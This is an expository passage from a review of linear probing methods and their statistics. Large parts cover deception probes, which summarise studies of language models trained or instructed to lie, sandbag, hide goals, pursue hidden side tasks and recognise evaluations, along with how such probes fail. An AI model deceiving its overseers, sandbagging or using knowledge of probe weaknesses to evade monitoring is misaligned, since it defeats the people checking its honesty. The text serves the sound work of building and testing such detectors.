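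Other results make the measure harder to use as a test of quality. The forward R² rose from 0.86 to 0.91 from the smallest to the largest of three DINOv3 models, while the reverse R² fell from 0.26 to 0.17, perhaps because larger models represent more things besides position. On two standard sets of artificial images, trained models had a higher forward R² than their untrained copies but a lower reverse R². The untrained copies' activations varied in only a few directions, which makes a high reverse R² easier to obtain.

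A low score also doesn't rule out a curved encoding. Suppose the activations contain nothing except the earlier circle of ten equally spaced digits, so that the digit determines them completely. The best linear prediction of the activations from the digit's value still has an R² of only 0.32, because a straight line cannot follow a circle. Using ten yes-or-no labels, one per digit, would raise it to 1. As with black and white in Othello, the result depends on how the researcher describes the property.

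## How can one tell which property a probe has learned?

Control tasks and untrained networks help show that a probe reads something the model learned in training, but they don't show which property it is. If every lie in the fitting data follows an instruction to lie, a probe can separate lies from honest answers perfectly by detecting the instruction. The instruction is a confound, a second property that varies with the labels. Truth and deception probes are especially prone to this problem because instructions, writing style and topic can all vary with the label. Researchers also hope to use these probes on models whose lies nobody has caught yet, where they would have no correct labels to check the probes against.

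### From true statements to deceptive instructions

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained classifiers on a model's activations for true and false statements, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth". Levinstein and Herrmann then tested such probes on negated versions of the same statements. Adding "not" to a true sentence makes it false, so a probe for truth should classify the two differently. According to Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, the probes misclassified negations even when the original statements were in their training data.

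A false statement also isn't necessarily a lie, since a model may be mistaken or writing fiction. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) therefore tried to detect the intention to deceive. They put the same factual statement after two system prompts (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation), one beginning "Pretend you are an honest person" and the other "Pretend you are a deceptive person". The probe had to predict which prompt the model had received. Natarajan and colleagues use the same method but leave out the last five tokens of the statement, so that the probe reads "The blue whale is the…" before the sentence becomes true or false.

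Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested their probe on situations quite unlike these short facts, including a model concealing insider trading and a model deliberately doing badly on safety tests (sandbagging). The AUROCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.999, but the probe sometimes flagged completely honest answers. Later work that Natarajan and colleagues cite found that probes of this type often flag fiction and role-play, so the probes may partly detect whether a model is recalling facts or inventing things.

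### Two labels, one probe

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, studied the problem in a game with two possible answers. The system prompt states the value of an access flag, 0 or 1. The user claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the value. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. The user supplies a code for the reply, such as L for 0 and K for 1. The code changes on every trial, so a probe can't find the value by detecting which letter the model is about to produce.

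Jayabahu used rewards to train models to play a game. A model gained 1 point for a true answer to an ally and lost 1 for a false one. It gained 1.5 points for a false answer to a rival and lost 2 for a true one. After this training, Gemma-2-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, lied to the rival on every trial in the evaluation.

Suppose a researcher wants a truth probe for this model and fits it on conversations with allies, where the model is honest. The probe could then learn either the true value of the flag or the answer that the game prescribes.

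| | Ally, flag 1 | Ally, flag 0 | Rival, flag 1 | Rival, flag 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Prescribed answer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

On every ally trial, the label for the true value is the same as the label for the prescribed answer. Fitting a probe to either one therefore uses the same activations and labels, and produces the same weights. Because of this aliasing, nothing in the fitting data supports calling the result a truth probe rather than a prescribed-answer probe. Adding more ally trials would not help, because the labels agree on those too.

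On rival trials the labels are always opposite, so the probe cannot do well on both. Here are four rival trials with invented scores.

| Trial | True value | Prescribed answer | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |

To find the AUROC for the true value, compare trials 1 and 2 with trials 3 and 4. Only one of the four pairs is in the right order (0.4 above 0.3), so the AUROC is 0.25. For the prescribed answer, trials 3 and 4 become the positive examples. Every pair that was in the wrong order is now in the right one and the reverse, so the AUROC is 0.75. With ties counting as half, this works for any set of scores:

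AUROC(prescribed answer) = 1 − AUROC(true value)

The two AUROCs sum to one because of the labels alone. The experiment was needed to determine which one is high.

#### Fitting on both kinds of trial

The remedy is to include examples on which the candidate properties differ. Jayabahu fitted a second probe for the true value, using both ally and rival trials, and tested it and the first probe on the same held-out rival trials. The table gives their AUROCs for the true value at the final layer.

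| Model | False answers to rivals | Fitted on ally trials | Fitted on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, trained by reward (three runs) | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained by reward | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, told to deceive rivals | 93.7% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, always gives rivals the same answer | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, always gives rivals the same answer | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

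The score of 0.006 means that the probe ranks the trials almost perfectly in reverse, so its AUROC for the prescribed answer is 0.994. A probe that finds no information scores about 0.5. The low score therefore doesn't show that the model has learned to hide the truth or has stopped representing it, and the 1.000 in the last column confirms that a linear probe can still read the flag. The last two rows show that aliasing doesn't always reverse the score. The fitting data don't determine which property the probe learns, so its behaviour on rival trials depends on the model.

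The probe fitted on both roles had about twice as many examples, 700 against roughly 350. Jayabahu did not run a comparison with equal numbers, so the experiment doesn't measure how much of the improvement comes from separating the labels. Size alone is an unlikely explanation, because the smaller set was already enough for a nearly perfect reversed ranking, but a probe fitted on 350 mixed trials would have settled the matter with little extra work.

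The probe fitted on both roles also can't be a weighted sum of the prescribed answer and the user's role. The flag is 1 when the prescribed answer is 1 and the user is an ally, or when that answer is 0 and the user is a rival. No weighted sum can express this, just as no linear probe could combine ownership and turn into the colour of an Othello disc. The activations must therefore contain the flag in some form other than these two separate features.

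That form may just be copied from the prompt, which states the flag. Jayabahu considers this the most important limitation. In a harder version, the model had to work out the flag's value by comparing two numbers. With a Gemma model instructed to deceive, a probe fitted on both roles stayed at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 only in later layers, whereas a stated flag was readable by layer 4. The delay suggests that the probe in later layers was not reading a copied word. However, three attempts to use reward to train a model to deceive in this version failed, so the contrast between 0.006 and 1.000 comes only from flags stated in the prompt.

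Fitting a probe only on affirmative statements can produce the same ambiguity. Suppose we call a statement "matched" if it names a city together with its own country. "Paris is in France" is matched and true, and "Paris is in Italy" is unmatched and false, so "matched" and "true" are the same label for affirmative statements. "Paris is not in France" is matched but false. The labels are opposite for negated statements, so a probe that had learned "matched" would get every one wrong. Bürger and colleagues (2024) found that a direction fitted on affirmative statements mixes truth with a component that depends on whether the sentence is negated. Adding negated statements to the fitting data separated truth from that component.

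#### Frozen and refitted probes

Researchers often compare probe scores between prompts or between versions of a model. They can fit one probe and apply it unchanged to every condition (a frozen probe), or fit a new one for each condition. If the scores of refitted probes differ, either the activations or the probes may have changed.

Jayabahu compared frozen and refitted probes on Llama-3.1-8B, using 15 different instructions for deceiving rivals. One instruction supplied the frozen probe, and the other 14 were the test conditions. All the probes were fitted only on ally trials. On rival trials, the frozen probe's AUROCs ranged from 0.875 to 1.000. The refitted probes' AUROCs ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, and the low values make it look as though some prompts reverse the model's representation of truth.

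The largest gap came from a single prompt, for which the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe scored 0.986. The activations were the same, so the difference was entirely due to the probes. The usual check on held-out data could not detect it, because both probes classified 100% of that prompt's held-out ally trials correctly. The model's behaviour did not explain the scores either. It deceived rivals at almost the same rate under two prompts (80.3% and 80.5%), but the refitted probes for those prompts scored 0.998 and 0.080.

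A frozen probe can also mislead. When Jayabahu took probes fitted on both roles with a stated flag and applied them to the version with a comparison, the AUROC fell as low as 0.282, but refitted probes reached 1.000 by layer 24. The frozen score measures whether an existing direction still works, and the refitted score measures whether any direction does, so a study that compares conditions should report both.

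### Choosing examples that separate the candidates

In the game, a researcher could easily list the candidate properties and find trials that had one but not another. With ordinary text, the researcher has to think of the candidates first. For a deception probe, the obvious candidates are that the model lied, that a prompt told it to lie, that the answer is false, and that the answer has a certain style.

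#### Instructions and lies

Contrast pairs remove many confounds at once, but only those that the pair holds constant. The pairs of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues keep the answer the same and change the instruction, so their label is the instruction. Jayabahu gives a formula for how often this label agrees with the property of interest, whether the model lied. With equal numbers of both instructions, the agreement is

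½ [(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive]

where d_honest and d_deceptive are the rates at which the model lies under each instruction. If it never lies under the honest one and lies 65% of the time under the deceptive one, the two labels agree on 82.5% of the examples. The other 17.5% can show which of them the probe follows.

Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, ran this test on Gemma 3 models. A system prompt told the model either to answer factual questions honestly or to give false answers. In 29% to 41% of the cases where it was told to give false answers, the model answered correctly anyway. On the 27-billion-parameter model, the probe separated honest answers from false answers given under the deceptive prompt with an AUROC of 1.000, and from correct answers given under that prompt with an AUROC of 0.998. A probe for false answers would have scored about 0.5 on the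 second comparison. The probe had therefore learned to recognise the deceptive prompt or, as Kumar also allows, an intention that the prompt creates. It could help find models that operate under deceptive instructions, but it can't show whether a particular answer is a lie.

Hollinsworth and colleagues built most of their data to prevent this confusion. A conversation contains an honest or deceptive answer, followed by a question such as "Did you answer accurately?", and the probe has to judge the "Yes" or "No" reply to that question.

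| First answer | Reply | The reply is |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | Yes | True |
| Honest | No | False |
| Deceptive | Yes | False |
| Deceptive | No | True |

If all four combinations are equally common, a probe that detects only the deceptive first answer is right half the time, and so is one that detects only the word "No". A probe can succeed only if the model has combined the two in its activations. The same method works for other properties whenever a researcher can vary the confound and the label independently.

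#### Defining the concept

For a concept such as ambition or envy, it is less clear which texts should count. *What are They Thinking?* (Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues, 2026) starts with a written definition and uses examples to draw the boundary of the concept. To avoid building the concept into the sentence structure, the researchers took 30,000 short passages from old books as templates and had a language model write two new texts from each, one with the concept and one without. A template in which a woman wants some girls to understand something became "I aim to reach a million followers this year" and "I need the followers to see this," each followed by a speaker and a tone of voice.

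The texts did not always turn out as requested, so the researchers used a second prompt to relabel them all according to the definition. They revised this prompt until its labels matched hand-assigned labels on more than 90% of at least 360 examples. They then kept only pairs in which one text had the concept and the other did not, which left between 8,296 and 15,350 examples for each of four concepts.

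Matching the sentence structure did not remove the clues in the vocabulary. For ambition, a linear probe on the average of the initial token vectors, before any layer of Llama-3-8B had processed them, was 87% accurate. A probe on the last token in the middle and final layers reached 91% to 92%, so a probe could get most of that accuracy from the words alone. Abdelwahab and colleagues also refitted their probes with shuffled labels, and accuracy fell to about 50%. This control is weak evidence of what the original probe had learned, because any probe's accuracy would fall this way when each example gets its own random label.

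A stricter test used longer stories in which only two of 32 sentences expressed the concept. The probe's score on the latest token rose above its cut-off in those two sentences and fell afterwards. An average over all the words so far did not show this pattern.

#### A classifier that sees only the text

A text-only baseline measures such clues directly. It is a classifier that receives the same texts and labels as the probe but has no access to the language model. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) gives an example from research on benchmark contamination, the presence of test questions in a model's training data. One widely used dataset compares Wikipedia articles from before a model's training cut-off with later ones. A probe by Liu and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.698 on this dataset, but old and new articles differ in topic and style, and classifiers with no access to the model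 also do well on it. When the questions used in training and those left out came from the same dataset, Liu and colleagues' probe scored only 0.540 and 0.519. The models had been trained on those questions only once or twice, so weaker memorization may explain part of the drop.

Braun requires the two groups to be so similar that, without contamination, nobody could use the text to tell them apart better than by guessing. Subtracting the text-only score afterwards is a poor substitute because that correction is uncertain. In one of Braun's tests, allowing for this uncertainty raised the p-value from 0.0075 to 0.0745. Braun also reads activations before the answer to a question appears, because later activations may reflect how well the model can answer the question, which is a different property from having seen it.

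A low score from a text-only classifier is reassuring only if the classifier is good. Kumar's baseline used weighted word counts and had an AUROC of about 0.48 to 0.56, compared with at least 0.998 for the probes. Word counts miss much of what distinguishes two texts, so another language model fitted to the same task would be a harder test. The scores below 0.5 may also be due to how the examples were split. Two answers to the same question share many words, so if one is in the fitting data and the other is in the test data, a word-based classifier tends to give the second the label of the first, which is wrong. Keeping both answers on the same side of the split avoids this.

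### Testing on new styles, subjects and datasets

No researcher will think of every confound. Another way to find them is to test the probe under distribution shift, on texts that differ from the fitting data. Ideally, the new texts keep the intended property but lack the accidental clues.

Kumar had the models answer in eight styles, including pirate, Shakespearean, formal and sarcastic. On the 27-billion-parameter model, the mean AUROC of a probe fitted on neutral answers fell to 0.485. When Kumar added four of the styles to the fitting data, the new probe reached 0.983 on the other four. He concludes that the first probe failed because its fitting data was too narrow. But the experiments also used different layers, and that difference matters more.

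| Layer | Fitting data | Mean AUROC, four unseen styles |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | Neutral | 0.485 |
| 34 | Neutral | 0.921 |
| 34 | Neutral and four other styles | 0.983 |

The move to layer 34 alone raised the score from 0.485 to 0.921, and adding the styles raised it by another 0.062. Varied data helped especially with sarcasm, where the AUROC rose from 0.793 to 0.932. More importantly, one could not tell from a nearly perfect score on neutral text that layer 27 was a bad choice.

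When a probe fails on a new dataset, several things have usually changed at once. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, changed them one at a time. They took 500 questions from a medical exam dataset, paired each with one correct and one wrong answer, and had a language model rewrite every pair in four styles, or registers: textbook prose, a patient's plain words, a doctor's abbreviated notes and casual internet language. They fitted probes on the textbook versions to distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. The probes' average AUROC across four models was 0.775 on held-out textbook questions.

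| What changed | Change in AUROC |
|---|---|
| Medical specialty | −0.031 |
| Register | −0.095 |
| Dataset: medical questions from MMLU | −0.12 |
| Dataset: MedMCQA, Indian entrance exams | −0.21 |

The register figure uses the best layer for each register, chosen on the test questions. Other ways of choosing the layer gave losses between 0.080 and 0.160, still smaller than the loss on MedMCQA. The format of the MedMCQA questions did not cause that loss. When Mishra and colleagues had 100 of them rewritten in the format of the original dataset, without changing the answers, the AUROC was 0.559 instead of 0.561. They suspect that the loss comes from how the exam writers wrote the wrong answers. If that is right, the probe had partly learned what wrong answers look like in one dataset.

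Fitting on all four registers raised the AUROC by an average of 0.061 on the three registers other than textbook prose and lowered it by at most 0.03 on textbook prose. But a probe fitted on one well-chosen register did about as well. Averaged over all four registers, the mixed probe scored 0.729 and a probe fitted only on the patients' version scored 0.728. Despite these shifts, the probes still tended to reject correct answers that contained an explicit negation, which is the oldest known failure.

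The hardest test for a probe is to detect a property that researchers did not induce in the model. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) uses Chinese models that often make false statements about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests, but sometimes answer correctly. The researchers fitted a linear probe on 306 pairs of simple facts, with the model instructed to be accurate or inaccurate, and applied it to the models' answers to 90 sensitive questions. The probe distinguished true answers from false ones, although its fitting data contained nothing about politics. However, the researchers had chosen the wording of the instructions partly based on its results on ten other sensitive questions, so the test was not entirely blind.

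They also compared the probe with showing the model its own answer and asking whether it was accurate. Asking worked better than the probe on Qwen3-32B, and the two were about equal on a smaller model. Similarly, Mishra and colleagues' probe beat the model's own yes-or-no judgement by 0.04 to 0.05 on the two smallest models, but by 0.01 at most on the two larger ones. This baseline is easy to run. A probe that only equals it may still be worth using because it takes less compute, but its performance is then weak evidence that it has found something the model would not report.

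### One deception probe or several?

Natarajan and colleagues argue that there is no single property of deception for a probe to find. They fitted 2,000 probes on Gemma-2-9B with different combinations of system prompts, factual statements, layers and tokens, and measured how much of the variation in AUROC each choice accounted for.

| Choice | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| System prompts | 70.6% |
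| Layer | 2.7% |
| Factual statements | 2.5% |
| Tokens | 0.6% |
| Unexplained | 23.6% |

On Llama-3.3-70B the prompts accounted for 71.0%. Such shares depend on how widely the researcher varies each factor. The study used prompts about topics ranging from white lies to forgery but compared only three layers (20, 25 and 31), so the result doesn't show that the layer is generally unimportant. Still, the wording of the instruction to lie, which many researchers might treat as a detail, largely determined what the probe learned.

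The researchers then compared probes on ten deception datasets. The original prompts of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues gave a mean AUROC of 0.689. The best single alternative, chosen on separate examples, reached 0.721. The mean rose to 0.797 when the researchers used prompts for specific types of deception and chose the best one for each dataset. The gain was largest on a dataset in which pressure in the prompt leads models to contradict facts they know. The original prompts scored 0.374 on this dataset, which is below chance, while prompts about lying under pressure scored 0.697.

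The 0.797 overestimates what matched probes would achieve, because the researchers selected each winner by its score on the test data. This inflates the result just as picking the best of many layers does, so Natarajan and colleagues describe the figure as a ceiling. They also report that matched probes often beat the original on synthetic data, where they knew the type of deception beforehand.

Kumar's results on transfer support the same conclusion. On the 27-billion-parameter model, a probe fitted on instructed lies scored 1.000 on new examples of the same kind, 0.460 on lies told in role-play and 0.147 on answers that contradict the model's own beliefs. The last score is far enough below chance to suggest that the probe found a feature whose relation to the label was reversed in the new data, as in the game with allies and rivals. Kumar also claims to have ruled out a single direction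 for deception, because a probe limited to one dimension had an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80. But that dimension was the one along which the activations varied most, which need not be related to deception. An ordinary linear probe also uses a single direction, and it scored at least 0.998 on the same task. The failure to transfer is better evidence that several properties are involved.

#### The case for broad data

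Hollinsworth and colleagues reach a more optimistic conclusion. Their dataset, FIBS, has 163,016 transcripts in 28 families, including question-and-answer conversations, deception games and false reports about using software tools. The families differ in how the false statement comes about, and the researchers balanced the labels and controlled for text length and number of messages.

Probes fitted on it worked in settings absent from the data. In one test, AI agents worked on a computing task while secretly pursuing a second task their user had not asked for. The best probe recognised the steps towards the hidden task with an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agent's visible actions. On a second collection of such tasks, the figures were 0.980 and 0.976.

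Another test used eight models that the researchers or others had trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. A denial reads the same whether or not it is a lie, so no text-only classifier could succeed. The probe distinguished denials of the model's real goal from denials of goals it did not have with an AUROC above 0.90 for five of the models. It scored 0.81 and 0.83 on two others, and 0.63 on one that deliberately underperforms on mathematics. The researchers argue that this last model may not believe it has the goal, and the probe's score rose to 0.93 after they put an example of the behaviour into the conversation. Their explanation is plausible, but the test becomes harder for the probe to fail if a failed detection can count as evidence about the model's beliefs. The model's own preference between the replies "Yes" and "No" did about as well as the probe, with a median AUROC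 of 0.913 against the probe's 0.908.

The success does not yet show that breadth was the cause. Detection of the hidden tasks improved steadily as the data grew from 3,000 transcripts to about 153,000, but the researchers drew equally from all 28 families at every size, so breadth stayed constant. They also probed larger and newer models than Natarajan and colleagues did, and the smallest model in each model family gave much lower scores. A direct test would keep the number of transcripts fixed, fit probes on 1, 5, 10 or 20 families, and measure the AUROC on families that none of the probes were fitted on.

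The two groups also mean different things by a general probe. Hollinsworth and colleagues look for statements that the model believes to be false. They leave out true but misleading statements, which Natarajan and colleagues cover in their prompts under headings such as evasion, concealment and partial truth. A probe may well detect false statements in many settings without detecting every form of deception.

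Even the broad probe had to be adapted somewhat to its task. For the second collection of agent tasks, the researchers made the added question specifically about "a hidden side task", because more general questions caused false alarms in long transcripts. On the first collection, the question's wording changed the AUROC by up to 0.33 for a model with 2 billion parameters, but by no more than 0.06 for models in the same family with 9 billion or more.

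## How many examples, prompts and models does a probing result need?

A probe's score depends on which texts, prompts and models the researcher chose. To judge how much the score would change with different choices, the researcher needs to know how many independent observations of each the study has. There are often far fewer than the size of the dataset suggests.

### Tokens from the same text

Suppose a researcher tests a probe for formal style on 25 formal and 25 informal texts and scores 100 tokens from each. That makes 5,000 scores, but tokens from one text share its topic, author and vocabulary. If a formal text happens to score low, most of its tokens will score low together.

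The intraclass correlation ρ measures this similarity. It is the share of the variation within a class that lies between texts rather than inside them. With m tokens per text, N tokens are worth about

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. The table applies this to a probe with an AUROC of 0.80. A 95% interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated studies.

| ρ | Equivalent number of independent tokens | Approximate 95% interval |
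|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 | 0.79 to 0.81 |
| 0.3 | 163 | 0.73 to 0.87 |
| 1 | 50 | 0.68 to 0.92 |

More tokens from the same 50 texts would hardly help. At ρ = 0.3, even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 50 / 0.3, or about 167, independent tokens.

The same problem arises when a researcher fills 10 sentence templates with 200 city names each. If the conclusion is about sentences in general, the dataset has only 10 observations of how a sentence can be worded, however many cities it includes. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), which describes a software library for comparing language models, cites work by Miller in which standard errors that account for groups of related examples were more than three times as large as the usual ones.

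### An interval for the AUROC

With 100 positive and 100 negative examples, an AUROC is based on 10,000 pairs, but each example takes part in 100 of them, so the pairs are not independent observations either. The cluster bootstrap avoids the problem by resampling whole texts:

1. From the 25 formal texts, draw 25 at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. Do the same for the informal ones.
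2. Take all the tokens of the texts drawn and compute the AUROC.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval.

This interval shows how much one fixed probe's result would vary on new texts. To measure how much the result would also vary with new fitting data, the researcher has to resample the fitting texts and refit the probe each time. The researcher also has to resample the fitting and test sets separately, because otherwise copies of one text could end up in both.

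Some datasets have examples that are grouped in two ways at once. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) studied language models trained to describe another model's activations in words. These models had to name a secret word that the other model had learned to hide. Combining 20 secret words, 100 prompts and three questions gave 6,000 answers. On one model, the best method's confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.940, with an interval of 0.934 to 0.946 when the researchers resampled individual answers.

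That interval is probably too narrow, because there were only 20 secret words and some were far harder than others. The researchers therefore checked their ranking of the methods in two more ways, first by resampling whole words, each with its 300 answers, and then by resampling words, prompts and questions together and keeping every combination of those drawn. For every model, the best method still beat the runner-up in at least 98% of the resamples. A comparison can be much more stable than the scores, since a hard word lowers the scores of both methods.

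The bootstrap is unreliable with very few groups, but an exact test may still work. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026), a study of demographic identity in a language model, had 240 results from 12 pairs of personas with 20 questions each. It computed one average effect per pair. If there is no effect, each of the 12 averages is equally likely to be positive or negative, which gives 2¹² = 4,096 equally likely patterns of signs. The p-value is the share of these patterns in which the 12 averages add up to at least the observed total.

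### Enough examples to detect a difference

Two probes tested on the same texts usually agree on most of them, and only the texts on which they disagree show which is better. McNemar's test uses just these. If probe A alone is right on b texts and probe B alone is right on c texts, the test computes

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Suppose A is 2 percentage points more accurate on 2,000 texts. If b is 120 and c is 80, χ² is 8 and the difference is clear. If b is 320 and c is 280, the accuracies differ by the same amount, but χ² is only 2.7.

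Power is the chance that a test will detect a difference of a given size, and researchers usually aim for 80%. For a true difference d in accuracy and a share s of texts on which the probes disagree, the number of test texts needed is roughly

n ≈ 7.85 s / d²

With d = 0.02, this gives about 2,000 texts when the probes disagree on 10% of them and 5,900 when they disagree on 30%. Halving d quadruples n. If the texts come in groups, n must also grow by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

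A small pilot study can supply s and a first guess at d. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, proposed a method that also covers the fitting data. It relies on a generalisation bound, a theorem that limits how far a fitted probe's accuracy can fall short of the best possible probe of its kind. The bound is

B = √(2 ln(2F/δ) / n)

where n is the number of fitting examples, F the number of different probes that the fit could produce, and δ the chance that the bound fails, which the study set at one in 100 million. If B is half the difference seen in the pilot, the errors of the two probes should not be able to reverse their order. For a linear probe on activations with 768 numbers, their calculation comes to about 384 / d² fitting examples.

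They compared these recommendations with simulations that repeatedly drew part of the test data and counted how often McNemar's test was significant. The ranges below come from pilots of five sizes.

| Comparison | Difference in pilot | Recommended fitting examples | Enough in simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT and a damaged BERT, detecting swapped words | 0.088 to 0.149 | 17,000 to 50,000 | 1,024 |
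| BERT and GloVe word vectors, detecting verb tense | 0.009 to 0.049 | 158,000 to 4.6 million | 16,384 |
| Linear and nonlinear probe, detecting swapped words | 0.007 to 0.022 | 0.8 to 7.8 million | More than 65,536 |

The recommendations were always large enough when there was a difference to find, but they were at least ten times larger than necessary. They also varied greatly with the pilot, because a small error in d has a large effect on 1/d².

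The bound's guarantee does not hold because Zhu and colleagues undercount the ways the probe's weights can be combined. They assume that each of the 769 weights can take 2³² values and multiply the two numbers to get F, but the correct count is (2³²)⁷⁶⁹. With that count, the recommendations would be about 350 times as large. The simulations are more useful, because a researcher can run them on pilot data and collect more data until the power is high enough.

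For the third comparison, Zhu and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of probe do not really differ and that collecting more data is pointless. A non-significant result cannot establish that by itself. An interval estimate of the difference would show how large an advantage is still consistent with the data.

### The cost of searching

Every additional comparison is another chance of a false positive. With 36 independent tests at the 5% level and no real effect anywhere, the chance of at least one significant result is

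1 − 0.95³⁶ ≈ 0.84

The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. Holm's method is slightly less strict. It multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one less than that, and so on, never letting a corrected value fall below the one before it. Chandrahas applied Holm's method to all 36 pairwise comparisons of nine language models' accuracy on a benchmark of 14,042 questions. After the correction, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were no longer significant.

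These corrections are too strict for layers, because neighbouring layers give similar results. A permutation test accounts for this without an estimate of how similar the results are. The researcher runs the full search and records the best score, then repeats the search with shuffled labels, each time refitting the probes at all layers and keeping only the best score. Braun calculates the p-value with the formula from the test against many random networks, using shuffled runs in place of the networks.

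Suppose the best of 32 layers has an AUROC of 0.60 on 100 positive and 100 negative examples. At that layer alone, perhaps 6 of 999 shuffles of the labels would do as well, for a p-value of (1 + 6) / (1 + 999), or 0.007. But the researcher picked the best layer, so each shuffle must use its own best layer too. If 89 of the shuffles then reach 0.60, the correct p-value is 0.09. The shuffled runs must also try any token positions, pooling rules and penalties that the researcher tried.

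Within each repetition, all layers must receive the same shuffled labels, as *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) specifies for comparisons between models. Shuffling separately for each layer would make the layers' shuffled scores independent and the best of them too high. The shuffle must also preserve how labels are grouped by text. If each text has a single label, all its tokens must receive the same shuffled label. If labels vary within a text, they can be shuffled within it. *One Mistake, Three Layers* (2026), a study of protein models, shuffled the labels of amino acids within each protein, which preserved each protein's share of positive examples. For contrast pairs, the researcher can swap the two labels in randomly chosen pairs.

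A small p-value means that the labels are related to the activations in some way. The relation may still come from a confound, or it may also appear in an untrained network, as with the dead salmon.

The permutation test also does not correct the winning score, so the final score still has to come from data not used in the search. The size of this effect varies between studies. For models of brain recordings, *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) found that choosing the layer on separate validation data lowered the best score by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in one case. In 9 of 36 cases, the intermediate layer went from scoring higher than the output to scoring lower. In *Character Information in Language Models* (2026), a study of what models represent about spelling, the difference was only 0.001 to 0.019.

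The data used for scoring should differ from the data used for selection in whatever way the conclusion requires. *Readable, Faithful, Used* searched 1,089 locations in a model, chose the best using three prompt templates and scored it on a fourth. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) chose its layer by cross-validation on the fitting data, keeping both members of each pair in the same fold, and used its evaluation sets only for the final scores.

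### Does evaluation awareness grow with model size?

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. A model with this ability could behave well only during safety tests. Researchers have looked for it with probes and asked whether larger models have more of it. Each model counts as only one observation when answering that second question.

Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, tested 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. For every layer, they computed the difference of means between prompts that suggest a test and prompts that suggest real use (deployment). They then scored 400 new prompts and kept the best layer of each model. Larger models tended to score higher, and the paper describes this relationship as a power law that would allow forecasts for future models.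 The researchers left out the Qwen family, whose scores did not follow the pattern, and suggested that these models had already seen some test questions in training.

*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) used nearly the same method on 11 models, including six from the Qwen 2.5 family. In the Gemma 2 models, AUROC fell with size, from 0.756 to 0.660 and then 0.586. In Qwen, it rose to 0.792 at 3 billion parameters, dropped to 0.690 at 7 billion and partly recovered at larger sizes. The best layer was about 97% of the way through the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, but 2% and 3% of the way through the two largest Qwen models.

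#### The same task in 36 framings

Neither result measures how much depends on the wording of the prompts. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) wrote six framings that announce an evaluation and six that suggest deployment, and crossed them to get 36 pairs. The task text inside the framings was byte-identical, so only the framing could make the probe directions differ.

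The main experiment used four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and the same 400 scoring prompts as the earlier studies. The score was the AUROC's largest distance from 0.5 at any layer. The table shows three of the 36 pairs, all with the same evaluation framing, which describes a trial watched by human supervisors.

| Deployment framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log size |
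|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent in the middle of a job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| Service answering requests from an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| Private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher would conclude from the first framing alone that awareness grows with model size, and from the third alone that it shrinks. Across all 36 pairs, the correlation ranged from −0.99 to +0.94 and was positive in 21 pairs and negative in 15. The smallest model scored highest under 11 framings, and the largest model scored highest under 14.

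The range of correlations alone is weak evidence. If four normally distributed scores are unrelated to model size, every correlation between −1 and 1 is equally likely, so 36 random results would look much the same. Noël therefore split the scoring prompts into two halves and measured each framing's slope on both. The slopes from the two halves had a correlation of 0.78, or 0.87 after a standard correction for the smaller number of prompts. Framings that favour large models on one half of the prompts thus tend to do so on the other half too, and chance in the choice of prompts cannot explain this.

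The directions also depended on the framing. Two directions fitted with the same framings on different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, where 1 means identical. With different framings, the average similarity was 0.37.

### Generalizability theory

Psychologists faced a similar problem with examinations. A student's mark depends on the questions and the examiner as well as the student. Generalizability theory, which Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, divides the variation in scores among these sources. Here, the model is the object of measurement (what researchers want to compare), and the framing and the sample of items are facets (conditions that could have been different).

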